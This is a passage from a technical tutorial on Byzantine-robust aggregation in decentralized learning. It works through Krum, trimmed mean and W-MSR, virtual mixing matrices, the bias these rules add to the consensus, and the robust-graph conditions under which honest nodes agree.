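| 1 | 0.35 | 6.33 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 8 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 36 | 18 | 2 |

The constant for trimmed mean is $f/(n-2f)$ times the constant for Krum, so it is smaller when $f < n/3$. It is zero when $f = 0$, because trimmed mean then discards no values and equals the ordinary mean.

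Krum's 6 is only an upper bound on $\kappa$, so it does not prove that Krum has any error at $f = 0$, but a simple example does. If half the messages are $-1$ and half are $+1$, the mean is 0 and the average squared distance from it is 1. Krum must return $-1$ or $+1$, so its squared error is also 1, and $\kappa$ must be at least 1. Allouah and colleagues use a similar arrangement, with $f$ false messages at $+1$, to prove that Krum's constant is at least 1/3 for every $f \ge 1$. Any rule that returns one of its inputs has this problem, however it chooses that input, because the mean need not be among them.

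Their version of Krum leaves the $f$ farthest messages out of each score, whereas the original leaves out $f + 1$. On 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7 with $f = 1$, it returns 2 instead of 1. The constant $\kappa$ matters for training because, in their analysis of gradient descent with a server, the squared gradient that remains in the long run is at most $4\kappa G^2$, where $G^2$ is the heterogeneity. With 20 workers and $f = 1$, this bound is about $1.4\,G^2$ for trimmed mean and $25\,G^2$ for Krum. These are worst-case bounds, so the ratio between the two rules' errors could be much smaller in practice.

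### Neighbours that copy different models

Without a server, each node runs Krum on its own neighbourhood. In Wu and colleagues' version, a node includes its own model among the candidates, so a node with $d_i$ neighbours scores $n = d_i + 1$ messages and needs at least $2f + 2$ neighbours, one more than trimmed mean needs. Node A from the trimmed-mean example has five neighbours, so it can use at most $f = 1$ with Krum and $f = 2$ with trimmed mean.

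On A's six messages, Krum gives A's own model (3, 4) a score of 12, C and D 20 each, B and E 28 each, and the attacker Z more than 22,000. Krum therefore outputs (3, 4), which happens to equal the honest average, but A has only kept its own model and incorporated nothing from its neighbours' models in that round. If the list left out A's own model, C and D would tie for the lowest score, and under the tie-break A would replace its model with C's (2, 3).

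A server produces one output for everyone, whereas nodes with different neighbours can produce different outputs. Suppose node P holds 2 and receives 0, 1, 6 and 7, while its neighbour Q holds 6 and receives 1, 2, 7 and 8. With $f = 1$, P has the same five values as in the first example and moves to 1. Q scores 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, and moves to 7. The distance between P and Q grows from 4 to 6, even though they share four of their five values and there is no attacker.

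In the mixing matrix, a node that selects an honest model gives it a weight of 1 and every other model a weight of 0. A model's column sum is therefore the number of nodes that selected it. If no node selects a model, not even the node that holds it, what it learned from its data is lost from the network unless other models had already incorporated it.

### Small changes that switch the selection

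Krum's output can jump when its inputs barely change. Take the messages 0, 1, 4, 7 and 8 with $f = 1$. The messages 1 and 7 tie for the lowest score, with 10 each. If the 4 becomes 3.99, Krum returns 1, and if it becomes 4.01, Krum returns 7. A change of 0.02 in one message therefore moves the output by 6. The same change would move a trimmed mean of the five values by less than 0.01.

*Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (Gillespie, 2026) proves the general result for Multi-Krum. At a tie, an arbitrarily small change can swap one selected message for another. If those two messages are a distance $\Delta$ apart, the output jumps by $\Delta/m$, where $m$ is the number of messages averaged, however small the change in the input. Even rounding can cause a swap, because two computers that add the same numbers in a different order may get scores that differ in the last digit and select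 different models.

An attacker can exploit this. Suppose four honest nodes hold 0, 1, 7 and 8 in a fully connected network with one Byzantine node. The attacker sends 3.99 to the nodes at 0 and 1, which both move to 1, and 4.01 to the nodes at 7 and 8, which both move to 7. By repeating these messages, the attacker can keep the two pairs at 1 and 7 indefinitely. This network satisfies $n \ge 2f + 3$. In the same network, the trimming rule of Dolev and colleagues would cut the spread of honest values to a third or less in every round.

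Gillespie addresses this by making every node run the filter on the same set of signed messages, using exact integer arithmetic and a fixed rule for ties. A node that signs two different messages for the same round has provably cheated and is permanently excluded. In a prototype with ten nodes, three of them Byzantine, the honest nodes produced identical outputs. The method ensures that nodes agree on Krum's output, but does not make that output more accurate. It also requires every message to reach every node, which gives up much of the saving from communicating only with neighbours.

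### Too few active neighbours

A node may have enough neighbours for Krum but hear from only some of them in a given round. Maric and Abbas (2026) study this problem in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, for a server whose workers participate intermittently. They stress that a round with $n$ below $2f + 3$ loses the guarantee but does not necessarily fail. The severity depends on how far $n$ falls below the threshold.

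At $n = 2f + 2$, the proof no longer applies, and Blanchard and colleagues left open whether the threshold could be lower. At $n = 2f + 1$, a simple attack works if $f$ is at least 2. Each score uses only the $f - 1$ nearest other messages, so $f$ identical false messages all score zero, however far they are from the honest ones. Suppose a node with $f = 2$ has the honest values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, including its own, and receives 90 from each of two attackers. With all seven messages, the honest values score far lower than the 90s, and Krum returns the message with the lowest score. If the neighbours at 3 and 4 go silent, each score uses only the nearest other message. The remaining honest values then score 1 and the 90s score 0, so Krum returns 90.

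When $n \le f + 2$, Krum has no distances to sum. Gillespie's convention is then to average all the messages. This always produces an output, but it restores the weakness of plain averaging in a case where attackers may be in the majority.

Maric and Abbas recommend that the server wait for more messages or skip the round. A node in a network can skip a round more easily than a server, because it can keep its own model and take another gradient step. Ignoring the problem is risky over a long run, because if each round independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe round in 300 is about 95%. Attackers can raise this chance by staying silent until few honest nodes are active.

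### Mixing in the node's own model

Krum's output may contain nothing of the node's own model, the only one it can trust. Wu and colleagues therefore allow a node to blend the two:

$$x_i^{t+1} = (1 - r_i)\,\text{Krum}_i + r_i\, x_i^{t+1/2}, \qquad 0 \le r_i < 1,$$

where $\text{Krum}_i$ is the message that node $i$ selected. With $r_i = 1/2$, a jump of 6 in the selection moves the node by only 3. A node that holds 2 and wrongly selects 90 ends up at 46. This is a smaller error, but the attackers can make up for it by sending a larger number, since identical false messages still score zero at $n = 2f + 1$.

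Blending does not remove the bias either. Suppose five honest nodes, all connected to one another, hold 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7 and only average, without gradient steps. With $r_i = 0$, they all copy 1 and agree after one round. With $r_i = 1/2$, they move to 0.5, 1, 1.5, 3.5 and 4, and their mean falls from 3.2 to 2.1. All distances between them halve, so Krum selects 1 again, and the nodes keep moving toward 1. With a larger $r_i$, they still converge to 1, but more slowly.

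Blending also doesn't end the stalemate between the pairs at 1 and 7. Each of those nodes selects a model equal to its own, so its model stays the same for every value of $r_i$. Wu and colleagues found that Krum performed poorly in their network trials, and that its contraction constant, which bounds its error relative to the spread of honest models, exceeds 1 even when every node is connected to every other.

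## Calculating how far filtering moves the consensus

The examples so far found the bias by running the filter and comparing the result with the honest average. Writing the filter as a matrix makes it possible to calculate the bias and trace it to particular nodes. Suppose there are $h$ honest nodes, and the new value of each one is a weighted average of honest values only:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j.$$

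The weights form the virtual mixing matrix $W$, which is row stochastic. It is "virtual" because the weights depend on which values the filter keeps, and no node sets them directly. False values can survive the filter, and a later step replaces them with honest ones.

### The shift in one round

Write $c_j$ for the sum of column $j$, which is the total weight that honest nodes give to node $j$. The new honest mean is $\frac{1}{h}\sum_j c_j x_j$, so one round moves the mean by

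$$\bar x^{\text{new}} - \bar x = \frac{1}{h}\sum_j (c_j - 1)\,x_j.$$

In the line P–Q–R with equal weights, the column sums are 5/6, 4/3 and 5/6. With the values 0, 6 and 3, the formula gives a shift of 0.5, which is the move from 3 to 3.5 found earlier.

The column sums add up to $h$, so the deviations $c_j - 1$ add up to zero. Replacing each $x_j in the formula with $x_j - \bar x$, its difference from the mean, therefore doesn't change the result. The shift is then the covariance between the nodes' column sums and their values. It is zero if the nodes already agree, and positive if nodes with high values tend to have high column sums.

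The shift is zero for every set of values only if $W$ is doubly stochastic, although for some sets of values it is zero even when the column sums are unequal. If node $j$ has the value 1 and all the others have the value 0, the shift is $(c_j-1)/h$, which is zero only if column $j$ sums to 1. Since $j$ can be any node, every column must sum to 1.

The mixing error summarizes the column sums in one number:

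$$\chi^2 = \frac{1}{h}\sum_j (c_j - 1)^2.$$

*On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (Ye, Zhu and Ling, 2023) calls $\chi^2$ the skewness of $W$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared shift in one round is at most $\chi^2$ times the disagreement. Wu and colleagues use this bound in their convergence proof. On the line, $\chi^2$ is 1/18 and the disagreement is 6, so the squared shift is at most 1/3, and its actual value is 0.25.

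$\chi^2$ is largest, at $h-1$, when every node copies the same model, as the five nodes running Krum did when they all moved to 1.

### Where repeated averaging ends

The shift in one round is not the final bias, because the next round moves the mean again. If $W$ stays the same, there is a shortcut: find a weighted mean that averaging does not change. Let $p$ be a list of nonnegative weights that sum to 1 and satisfy

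$$p_j = \sum_i p_i\,w_{ij} \quad \text{for every } j, \qquad \text{or } p^\top W = p^\top.$$

Such a $p$ is a left eigenvector of $W$ with eigenvalue 1. After one round, the weighted mean is

$$\sum_i p_i x_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_j\Big(\sum_i p_i w_{ij}\Big)x_j = \sum_j p_j x_j,$$

the same as before. If the nodes eventually agree on a common value, their weighted mean is that value, so the consensus point must be $\sum_j p_j x_j$, calculated from the starting values. It equals the honest average for all starting values only if every $p_j$ is $1/h$. Putting $p_j = 1/h$ into the equation above shows that every column of $W$ must then sum to 1.

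A node's column sum counts the weight it receives from every node equally, whereas its weight in $p$ counts weight from influential nodes more, because those nodes pass its influence on to others.

When every node gives equal weight to itself and each of its neighbours, $p_j$ is proportional to $d_j + 1$, where $d_j$ is the number of neighbours of node $j$. For the line, $p$ is (2/7, 3/7, 2/7), so the consensus is 24/7.

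A star network shows how large the effect can be. A hub holds 10 and has links to three leaves, which each hold 0 and have no other links. With equal weights,

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/4\\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 & 0\\ 1/2 & 0 & 1/2 & 0\\ 1/2 & 0 & 0 & 1/2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad p = (0.4,\ 0.2,\ 0.2,\ 0.2).$$

The consensus is $0.4 \times 10 = 4$, while the honest average is 2.5. The hub's column sums to 7/4 and each leaf's to 3/4, so $\chi^2 = 0.1875$. In the first round, the hub moves to 2.5 and the leaves to 5, which raises the mean from 2.5 to 4.375. The mean then falls to 3.91 and settles at 4. If one of the leaves held the 10 instead, the consensus would be 2, so the same network can bias the result above or below the honest average.

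This example has no attacker, and no node discards any messages. A perfect filter, which would remove exactly the false messages and average the rest equally, would have the same bias on a network whose honest nodes were connected this way.

### What training then minimizes

With gradient steps, node $j$ sends $x_j^t - \alpha\,g_j(x_j^t)$ instead of $x_j^t$. Taking the same weighted mean of the new models gives

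$$\sum_j p_j x_j^{t+1} = \sum_j p_j x_j^t - \alpha \sum_j p_j\, g_j(x_j^t).$$

Once the models are close together, this is gradient descent on $\sum_j p_j f_j$, which weights node $j$'s loss by $p_j$. The intended objective weights every loss by $1/h$.

Wu and colleagues work this out for losses of the form $f_j(x) = \frac12\|x - z_j\|^2$, where $z_j$ is the model that fits node $j$'s data best. The weighted mean $y^t = \sum_j p_j x_j^t$ then follows

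$$y^{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,y^t + \alpha\sum_j p_j z_j,$$

and converges to $\sum_j p_j z_j$. The plain average of the losses has its minimum at the plain average of the $z_j$. In the star, if the hub's data favour 10 and the leaves' data favour 0, training converges to 4 instead of 2.5.

Starting every node from the same model does not help here, although it would remove the bias in pure averaging. The factor $1-\alpha$ erases the starting values, and the gradients keep reintroducing the differences between the datasets. A smaller step size doesn't help either. With a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.1, the hub settles at 3.88 and the leaves at 4.08. Smaller steps bring these values closer together, but their weighted mean stays at 4.

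The weights in $p$ depend on the network and the filter, not on the quality or amount of data. In a network of hospitals with equal averaging weights, a small clinic with many links would get more weight than a large hospital with few.

### An attacker that repeats an honest value

On a complete network, where every node is linked to every other, equal weights are doubly stochastic, so plain averaging has no bias. Any bias must then come from the filter and the attacker.

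Suppose four honest nodes hold 0, 2, 4 and 6 in a complete network with one Byzantine node, which sends 6 to all of them. Each honest node uses trimmed mean with $f = 1$ and keeps its own value.

| Own value | Received | Kept | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4, 6, 6 | 4, 6 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 0, 4, 6, 6 | 4, 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 0, 2, 6, 6 | 2, 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 2, 4 | 4 |

The honest mean moves from 3 to 3.83. Where a node keeps one 6 and drops the other, the two are interchangeable, so the 6 it keeps can count as the honest one. This gives the matrix

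$$W = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 1\\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 1\\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 1\\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

whose columns sum to 1/3, 1, 4/3 and 4/3. The shift is $\frac14\left(\frac13\cdot 4 + \frac13\cdot 6\right) = 0.83$, as the table shows, and $\chi^2$ is 1/6.

No honest node uses a false number here. Trimming removes the attacker's extra 6 as the largest value, so three of the nodes keep the honest 6, but every node still drops the 0.

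The long-run effect is larger. The only nonzero entry in the column for the node at 0 is the weight of 1/3 that the node gives itself. Its entry in $p$ must therefore satisfy $p_1 = p_1/3$, so it is zero, and the other three nodes get 1/3 each. If the attacker keeps sending 6, the same node stays lowest and the others keep dropping its value, so the honest nodes converge to $(2+4+6)/3 = 4$. If the attacker sends 0 in every round instead, they converge to 2. The attacker can therefore move the consensus by 1 in either direction while sending only a number that an honest node held at the start.

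### A lone outlier with no attacker

In another example, again with $f = 1$, a complete network has five honest nodes, four holding 0 and one holding 10. The nodes at 0 each drop the 10 and one 0, and stay where they are. The node at 10 receives four 0s, keeps two of them, and moves to 3.33, then 1.11, 0.37 and so on, so the network converges to 0. Plain averaging would reach the honest average, 2, in one round.

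The outlier's column sums to 1/3, all from its own row, so its weight in $p$ is again zero. The first shift is $\frac15\left(-\frac23\cdot 10\right) = -1.33$, which moves the mean from 2 to 0.67.

Training does not restore the influence of the outlier's data. If the outlier's local optimum is 10, the other four nodes' is 0, and the step size is 0.1, the outlier settles at 0.48 and the others stay at 0, although the average loss is lowest at 2. Likewise, the children's hospital's data slightly affect its own model and have no effect on the other nodes' models.

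If a second node starts at 10, the honest average is 4. The three nodes at 0 each receive two 10s and can drop only one, so they move to 3.33. The two nodes at 10 each keep two 0s and also move to 3.33. All five agree after one round, and the bias falls from 2 to 0.67 because there are now more unusual nodes than each filter can discard.

### Replacing false values with honest ones

In the attack above, the surviving 6 equalled an honest value. But a false value that no honest node sent can also survive, and it has no column in a matrix over honest nodes. The solution is to move its weight to honest values that the filtering node discarded.

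For a single false value, this is the substitution Wu and colleagues use. It splits the false value's weight between two honest values, one dropped at the top and one at the bottom.

Fang and colleagues adapt a more general version by Vaidya, which covers any number of false values. Let $q$ be $f$ minus the number of false values that the node discarded. The node drops $f$ values from each end of the sorted list, and at most $f - q$ of these are false, so at least $q$ of the values dropped at each end are honest. If a false value survives, the node discarded at most $f-1$ others, so $q$ is at least 1. The surviving value then lies between the average of $q$ honest values dropped at the top and the average of $q$ dropped at the bottom, so its weight can be divided among the nodes that sent those honest values.

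Their worked example has five honest nodes, numbered 1 to 5 here, which hold 7, 5, 4, 2 and 2 in one coordinate. The attacker controls no node but corrupts two links: node 1 receives 3 instead of 5 from node 2, and node 5 receives 6 instead of 4 from node 3. With $f = 1$, node 1 receives 3, 4, 2 and 2, drops the 4 and one 2, and averages the rest with its own 7 to get 4. The false 3 has a weight of 1/3 and lies halfway between the dropped 4 and 2, so 1/6 goes to each of their senders. Node 5 keeps the false 6 with a weight of 1/2. Since $6 = \frac45\cdot 7 + \frac15\cdot 2$, node 1 gets 2/5 and node 4 gets 1/10. The full matrix is

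$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 & 0 & 1/6 & 1/3 & 1/6\\ 1/10 & 1/2 & 1/4 & 3/20 & 0\\ 3/20 & 1/4 & 1/2 & 0 & 1/10\\ 3/20 & 1/4 & 0 & 1/2 & 1/10\\ 2/5 & 0 & 0 & 1/10 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the matrix by the starting values gives 4, 4.5, 4.5, 3.5 and 4, the same values the filter produces. The columns sum to about 1.13, 1, 0.92, 1.08 and 0.87, and the mean moves from 4 to 4.1.

Nodes 2, 3 and 4 received no false values, yet their rows include values that they discarded, because Fang and colleagues also move half the weight of each surviving honest neighbour to discarded ones. Node 2, for example, kept the 4 from node 3 and dropped 7 and 2. Since 4 lies between 2 and 7, half its weight can move to the nodes that sent those values without changing the result. This spreads the weight over enough honest links for Fang and colleagues to prove that the nodes agree.

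That step is optional, and they call their matrix one admissible choice. Without it, the matrix is

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 & 0 & 1/6 & 1/6 & 1/3\\ 0 & 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1/2 & 0 & 1/2 & 0\\ 2/5 & 0 & 0 & 1/10 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This produces the same five new values and the same shift of 0.1, but the column sums now range from 0.73 to 1.5. The mixing error $\chi^2$ is 0.086, almost nine times the 0.010 for the first matrix. The value of $\chi^2$ therefore depends on which matrix is used, even when both describe the same round exactly.

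### Matrices that change every round

The two matrices also have different left eigenvectors. If every later round used the same matrix, the nodes would converge to 4.07 under $W$ and 4.5 under $W'$. They actually settle on 29/7, or about 4.14, if the attacker stops after the first round and the nodes continue to trim.

Both matrices are exact for the values in that round, but the weights change if the filter keeps different neighbours in the next round. The eigenvector gives the right consensus only if the same matrix applies in every round. It did in the two complete networks above, because the same node's value stayed at the end of the range and the other nodes kept discarding it.

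When the matrices change, the calculation requires their product. After rounds $0$ to $t$, the nodes' values are

$$x^{t+1} = W(t)\,W(t-1)\cdots W(0)\,x^0.$$

Fang and colleagues show that the rows of this product become identical if the network is sufficiently connected. The common row replaces $p$ and contains the weight of each node's starting value in the consensus. An attacker who influences which values survive also influences these weights, but the weights remain nonnegative and sum to 1.

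Trimmed mean filters each parameter separately, so each parameter has its own sequence of matrices and its own final weights. A hospital might have a weight of 0.3 for one parameter and zero for another. The trained model therefore may not minimize any single weighted average of the hospitals' losses. When gradient steps come between filtering rounds, the weights can also change during training. The objective $\sum_j p_j f_j$ is thus exact for a fixed matrix, but only a guide to what a real filter does.

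### A fixed matrix with an error term

Wu and colleagues take a different approach, with a matrix that does not depend on the messages. They choose a row-stochastic $W$ over the honest nodes and compare the filter's output $F_i$ at node $i$ with the weighted average $\hat x_i = \sum_j w_{ij}x_j$. The contraction constant $\rho$ is a number for which

$$\|F_i - \hat x_i\| \le \rho\,\max_j \|x_j - \hat x_i\|$$

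at every honest node, where $j$ ranges over node $i$ and its honest neighbours. If $\rho = 0$, the filter computes exactly the average given by $W$. Otherwise, $\rho$ limits the remainder relative to the spread of the honest neighbourhood.

For trimmed mean, Ye and colleagues use the matrix that gives equal weight to a node and all its honest neighbours, including those whose values it discards. In the attack on 0, 2, 4 and 6, every entry of this matrix is 1/4 and every $\hat x_i$ is 3. The matrix is doubly stochastic, so $\chi^2$ is zero and all of the bias is in the remainder. The outputs 3.33, 4, 4 and 4 differ from 3 by up to 1, which is a third of the distance from 3 to the farthest honest value.

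For a single parameter on this network, $\rho = 1/3$ is enough for any attack. The highest output that an attacker can cause at a node is the average of the honest values without $a$, the smallest one the node received. This differs from $\hat x_i$ by

$$\frac{4\hat x_i - a}{3} - \hat x_i = \frac{\hat x_i - a}{3},$$

which is at most a third of the largest distance. The same argument applies to the lowest output, and every other attack gives a result between the two.

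General bounds are much looser. The formula of Ye and colleagues gives 1/2 for this network if the filter removes every false message, and 5/3 if some may remain. For a single parameter, $\rho = 1$ is always enough, because both the output and $\hat x_i$ lie within the range of the honest values. With $D$ parameters and $r$ honest neighbours, the errors in separate coordinates can add up, so this argument gives only the smaller of $\sqrt{D}$ and $\sqrt{r+1}$. The same factor multiplies the bounds of Ye and colleagues.

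### The same bias in W or in ρ

With a fixed matrix, the shift in one round has two parts:

$$\bar x^{\text{new}} - \bar x = \frac1h\sum_j (c_j - 1)\,x_j + \frac1h\sum_i (F_i - \hat x_i).$$

The column sums of the equal-weight matrix include only the bias from honest nodes having different numbers of honest neighbours. The remainder, which $\rho$ bounds, contains the effects of discarded honest values and of false values that pass the filter. The exact matrices of Fang and colleagues have no remainder, so their column sums include all the bias.

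| Example | Honest mean | Consensus | $\chi^2$, exact matrix | $\chi^2$, equal weights | Largest remainder in round 1, relative to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, no filtering | 2.5 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Attacker sends 6 | 3 | 4 | 0.17 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Lone outlier | 2 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 1/4 |

The $\chi^2$ of 0.11 for the lone outlier assumes that the four nodes at 0 share the remaining weight equally. Because those nodes hold the same value, any other division would describe the round equally well but give a different $\chi^2$.

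The approximate description also allows different choices of $W$, because a matrix that approximates the rule less closely still qualifies if $\rho$ is large enough. The star can be described with Metropolis-Hastings weights, even though its nodes use equal ones. This matrix is doubly stochastic, so $\chi^2$ is 0. A leaf has $\hat x_i = 2.5$ but moves to 5, and this difference is a third of the distance between 2.5 and the hub's 10. The ratio is the same for any starting values, and the hub's own row is exact, so $\rho$ is 1/3. The pairs $\chi^2 = 0.1875$, $\rho = 0$ and $\chi^2 = 0$, $\rho = 1/3$ therefore describe the same averaging rule, whose consensus is 4. A doubly stochastic $W$ rules out bias only when $\rho$ is also zero.

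Wu and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both leave open how to find the best pair for a given filter. A poor choice of matrix can therefore make error bounds based on $\rho$ and $\chi^2$ large, even if the filter works well. These bounds also don't account for errors that cancel. If the only nodes hold the values 0, 2, 4 and 6 and trim with $f = 1$, they move to 2, 3, 3 and 4. The remainders $-1$, 0, 0 and 1 cancel, so the mean stays at 3, but $\rho$ must still be large enough to cover the errors of 1.

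The fixed matrix is easier to use before training because it depends only on the links between honest nodes. Calculating an exact matrix requires seeing every message and knowing which ones were false, which is possible in a simulation but not for a node in a live network.

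## Checking whether honest nodes can agree at all

The left eigenvector gives the consensus point only if the nodes settle on a common value. Filtering can prevent agreement even when every node is honest.

### Two groups that never move

Wu and colleagues demonstrate this with six honest nodes in what they call the two-castle problem. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 hold the value $z_1$, and nodes 4, 5 and 6 hold $z_2$. Each node is linked to the other two nodes in its group and to two of the three in the other group. Node 1, for example, is linked to nodes 2, 3, 5 and 6. Including its own value, each node has three values from its own group and two from the other.

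Each node's loss is lowest at the value it already holds, so its gradient is zero and only the aggregation step can move it. If the nodes take the median, node 1 gets the median of $z_1, z_1, z_1, z_2, z_2$, which is $z_1$. The other group stays at $z_2$ for the same reason. Blending the median with the node's own model changes nothing, because the two are equal. The average loss is lowest halfway between the groups, but no node moves towards it.

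Trimmed mean can escape, depending on $f$. With $f = 1$, node 1 drops one $z_1$ and one $z_2$ from the four values it received, and averages the other two with its own to get $(2z_1 + z_2)/3$. With $f = 2$, it drops all four and has nothing left to average with its own value. For $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 6$, one round gives:

| Rule | Nodes at 0 move to | Nodes at 6 move to | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|
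| Equal-weight average | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Trimmed mean, $f=1$ | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| W-MSR, $f=1$ | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean or W-MSR, $f=2$ | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Median | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Krum, $f=1$ | 0 | 6 | 6 |

With trimmed mean and $f = 1$, the gap between the two groups shrinks to a third of its size each round, and the nodes converge to the honest average, 3, because the groups are symmetric. Krum stalls because the three identical values from a node's own group have a score of zero, so the node keeps selecting its own group's value.

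Each node here has four neighbours, which rules out $f = 2$ because trimming would need at least $2f + 1 = 5$. But in some networks, the honest nodes fail to agree even though every node has plenty of neighbours.

### Robust graphs

LeBlanc and colleagues found that agreement among honest nodes depends on whether individual nodes have enough links out of their own group. A set of nodes is $r$-reachable if at least one node in it has at least $r$ neighbours outside the set. A network is $r$-robust if, for every pair of nonempty, disjoint sets of nodes, at least one of the sets is $r$-reachable.

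The six-node network is 2-robust. Of any two disjoint sets of nodes, at least one has three members or fewer. Each node in that set has at most two of its four links inside the set, so at least two lead outside. The network is not 3-robust because, when the two sets are the two castles, every node has exactly two links outside its own set.

W-MSR drops at most $f$ values above a node's own and at most $f$ below. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that under this rule the honest nodes are certain to agree if the network among them is $(f+1)$-robust. Suppose they never agree. Then some nodes stay near the highest honest value and others near the lowest. In one of these two sets, say the high one, some node has at least $f+1$ honest neighbours outside the set, all with lower values. It can drop only $f$ lower values, so it must use at least one from outside and move down. Repeating the argument eventually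 empties one of the sets, which contradicts the assumption that both persist.

If the honest network is not $(f+1)$-robust, it contains two non-empty, disjoint sets in which no node has more than $f$ honest neighbours outside its own set. If one set starts with the lowest value and the other with the highest, every node in them discards all the values it receives from honest nodes outside its set, so neither set's value changes. Byzantine nodes can maintain this disagreement by sending each set its own value, but it persists even without them.

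When $f = 0$, the condition becomes 1-robustness, which for two-way links is the same as being connected. This is consistent with plain averaging, which reaches agreement on any connected network.

Plain trimming always drops $f$ values from each end, so it needs a more robust network than W-MSR does. The exact condition, found by Vaidya and colleagues, is equivalent to the network staying $(f+1)$-robust after any $f$ or fewer nodes are removed. For example, a triangle of honest nodes is 2-robust, so W-MSR with $f = 1$ brings its nodes to agreement. Under plain trimming, each node drops both values it receives and keeps its own. A complete network of $n$ nodes is $\lceil n/2 \rceil$-robust, and removing $f$ nodes leaves a complete network of $n - f$, so the condition for plain trimming becomes $n \ge 3f + 1$. Dolev and colleagues had the same threshold for their rule.

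### The level needed for each kind of attacker

The required level depends on whether attackers can send different values to different neighbours. LeBlanc and colleagues call an attacker "malicious" if it must send everyone the same value. For W-MSR, their results are:

| Attackers | Condition for agreement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantine, at most $f$ in the network or at most $f$ next to any honest node | Honest network is $(f+1)$-robust | Necessary and sufficient |
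| Malicious, at most $f$ in the network | Whole network is $(f+1, f+1)$-robust | Necessary and sufficient |
| Malicious, at most $f$ next to any honest node | Whole network is $(2f+1)$-robust | Sufficient; $(f+1)$-robustness is necessary |

The condition uses two numbers because the few nodes with enough neighbours outside their set may be attackers. A network is $(r, s)$-robust if, for every two disjoint sets of nodes, either every node in one of the sets has at least $r$ neighbours outside that set, or at least $s$ nodes across the two sets have at least $r$ neighbours outside their own set. If there are at most $f$ attackers, setting $s = f+1$ ensures that they cannot occupy all the well-connected positions.

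In the last row, the sufficient and necessary levels differ, but the sufficient level cannot safely be lowered even to $2f$. *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (2011) constructs $2f$-robust networks in which the honest nodes still fail to agree. For $f = 1$, one node holds the lowest value and receives values from two neighbours, an honest one with a higher value and an attacker that repeats the node's own value. The node discards the honest neighbour's value, so its own never changes. Another node is stuck at the highest value in the same way.

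An operator usually doesn't know which nodes are honest, so the condition in the first row is hard to check directly. The condition holds if the whole network is $(2f+1)$-robust, because each honest node loses at most $f$ neighbours when the Byzantine nodes are removed.

### Checking a network by hand

A clique is a group in which every node is linked to every other. Two ten-node cliques joined by a single link form a dumbbell. If the cliques are the two sets, the node at each end of that link has one neighbour outside its set, and the other nodes have none. Neither set is 2-reachable, so the dumbbell is only 1-robust, and agreement is not guaranteed even for $f = 1$.

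If one clique holds 0 and the other holds 6, the bridge node on the first side receives nine 0s and one 6. It drops the 6 and stays at 0. Enlarging the cliques doesn't help, because it only adds links within each side.

More links between the cliques may not help either. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, pair every node in one clique with a different node in the other. With 100 nodes, each node has 50 neighbours, and an attacker would have to remove 50 nodes to disconnect the network. But each node has only one neighbour in the other clique, so the network is still only 1-robust and trimming with $f = 1$ can stall. The usual measures of connectivity count a group's total links, which doesn't show whether enough of them reach the same node for outside values to survive filtering.

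One bad pair of sets is enough to rule out a guarantee, so it makes sense to start with likely divisions, such as sites, companies or continents. Proving that no bad pair exists is much harder. The number of pairs to check grows from 301 with six nodes to about 1.7 billion with 20. Zhang and colleagues proved that the general problem is coNP-complete for every $r \ge 2$, so probably no method is fast on all large networks.

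Building a robust network is easier than checking whether an existing one is robust. LeBlanc and colleagues show that an $r$-robust network remains $r$-robust if each new node connects to at least $r$ existing ones. To protect against one Byzantine neighbour per honest node, an operator could start with a complete network of five nodes, which is 3-robust, and connect each new node to at least three existing ones.

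Random networks also tend to be robust. If each possible link among $n$ nodes exists independently with probability $p$, Zhang and colleagues prove that $r$-robustness appears at the same threshold as having at least $r$ neighbours everywhere:

$$p = \frac{\ln n + (r-1)\ln\ln n}{n}.$$

For 1,000 nodes, this is an average of about 9 neighbours for 2-robustness and 11 for 3-robustness, although the theorem is exact only as $n$ tends to infinity. The theorem helps explain why Yang and Bajwa found that random networks often met their condition once every node had enough neighbours. A dumbbell of 1,000 nodes is only 1-robust, even though each node has at least 499 neighbours.

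If the links can't change, nodes can relay messages so that others receive them from further away. *Event-triggered Approximate Byzantine Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) describes a network that fails a strengthened version of the 2-robustness test when nodes receive messages only from their neighbours, but passes when messages travel two hops.

### When nodes agree without the guarantee

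The conditions in the table are necessary for a guarantee that covers every set of starting values and every permitted attack. A particular run can succeed without meeting them. In the dumbbell, if both cliques have the same data and the loss has a single minimum, each clique can find that minimum on its own, and the two will agree even if no information crosses the bridge.

Krum can stop honest nodes from agreeing, as it does in the six-node network, but it doesn't always. When Wu and colleagues used Krum to train a simple digit classifier on a larger two-castle network with ten honest nodes and no attack, the nodes ended up with almost identical models.

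The conditions also apply only to rules that discard neighbours in this way. A rule that limits the influence of a distant message without removing it may still let the two sides of a dumbbell graph reach agreement.

### Dumbbell experiments without attackers

He and colleagues tested whether this failure occurs when nodes train neural networks. They used a dumbbell with ten nodes in each clique and no Byzantine nodes. The nodes trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and both cliques had the same mix of classes.

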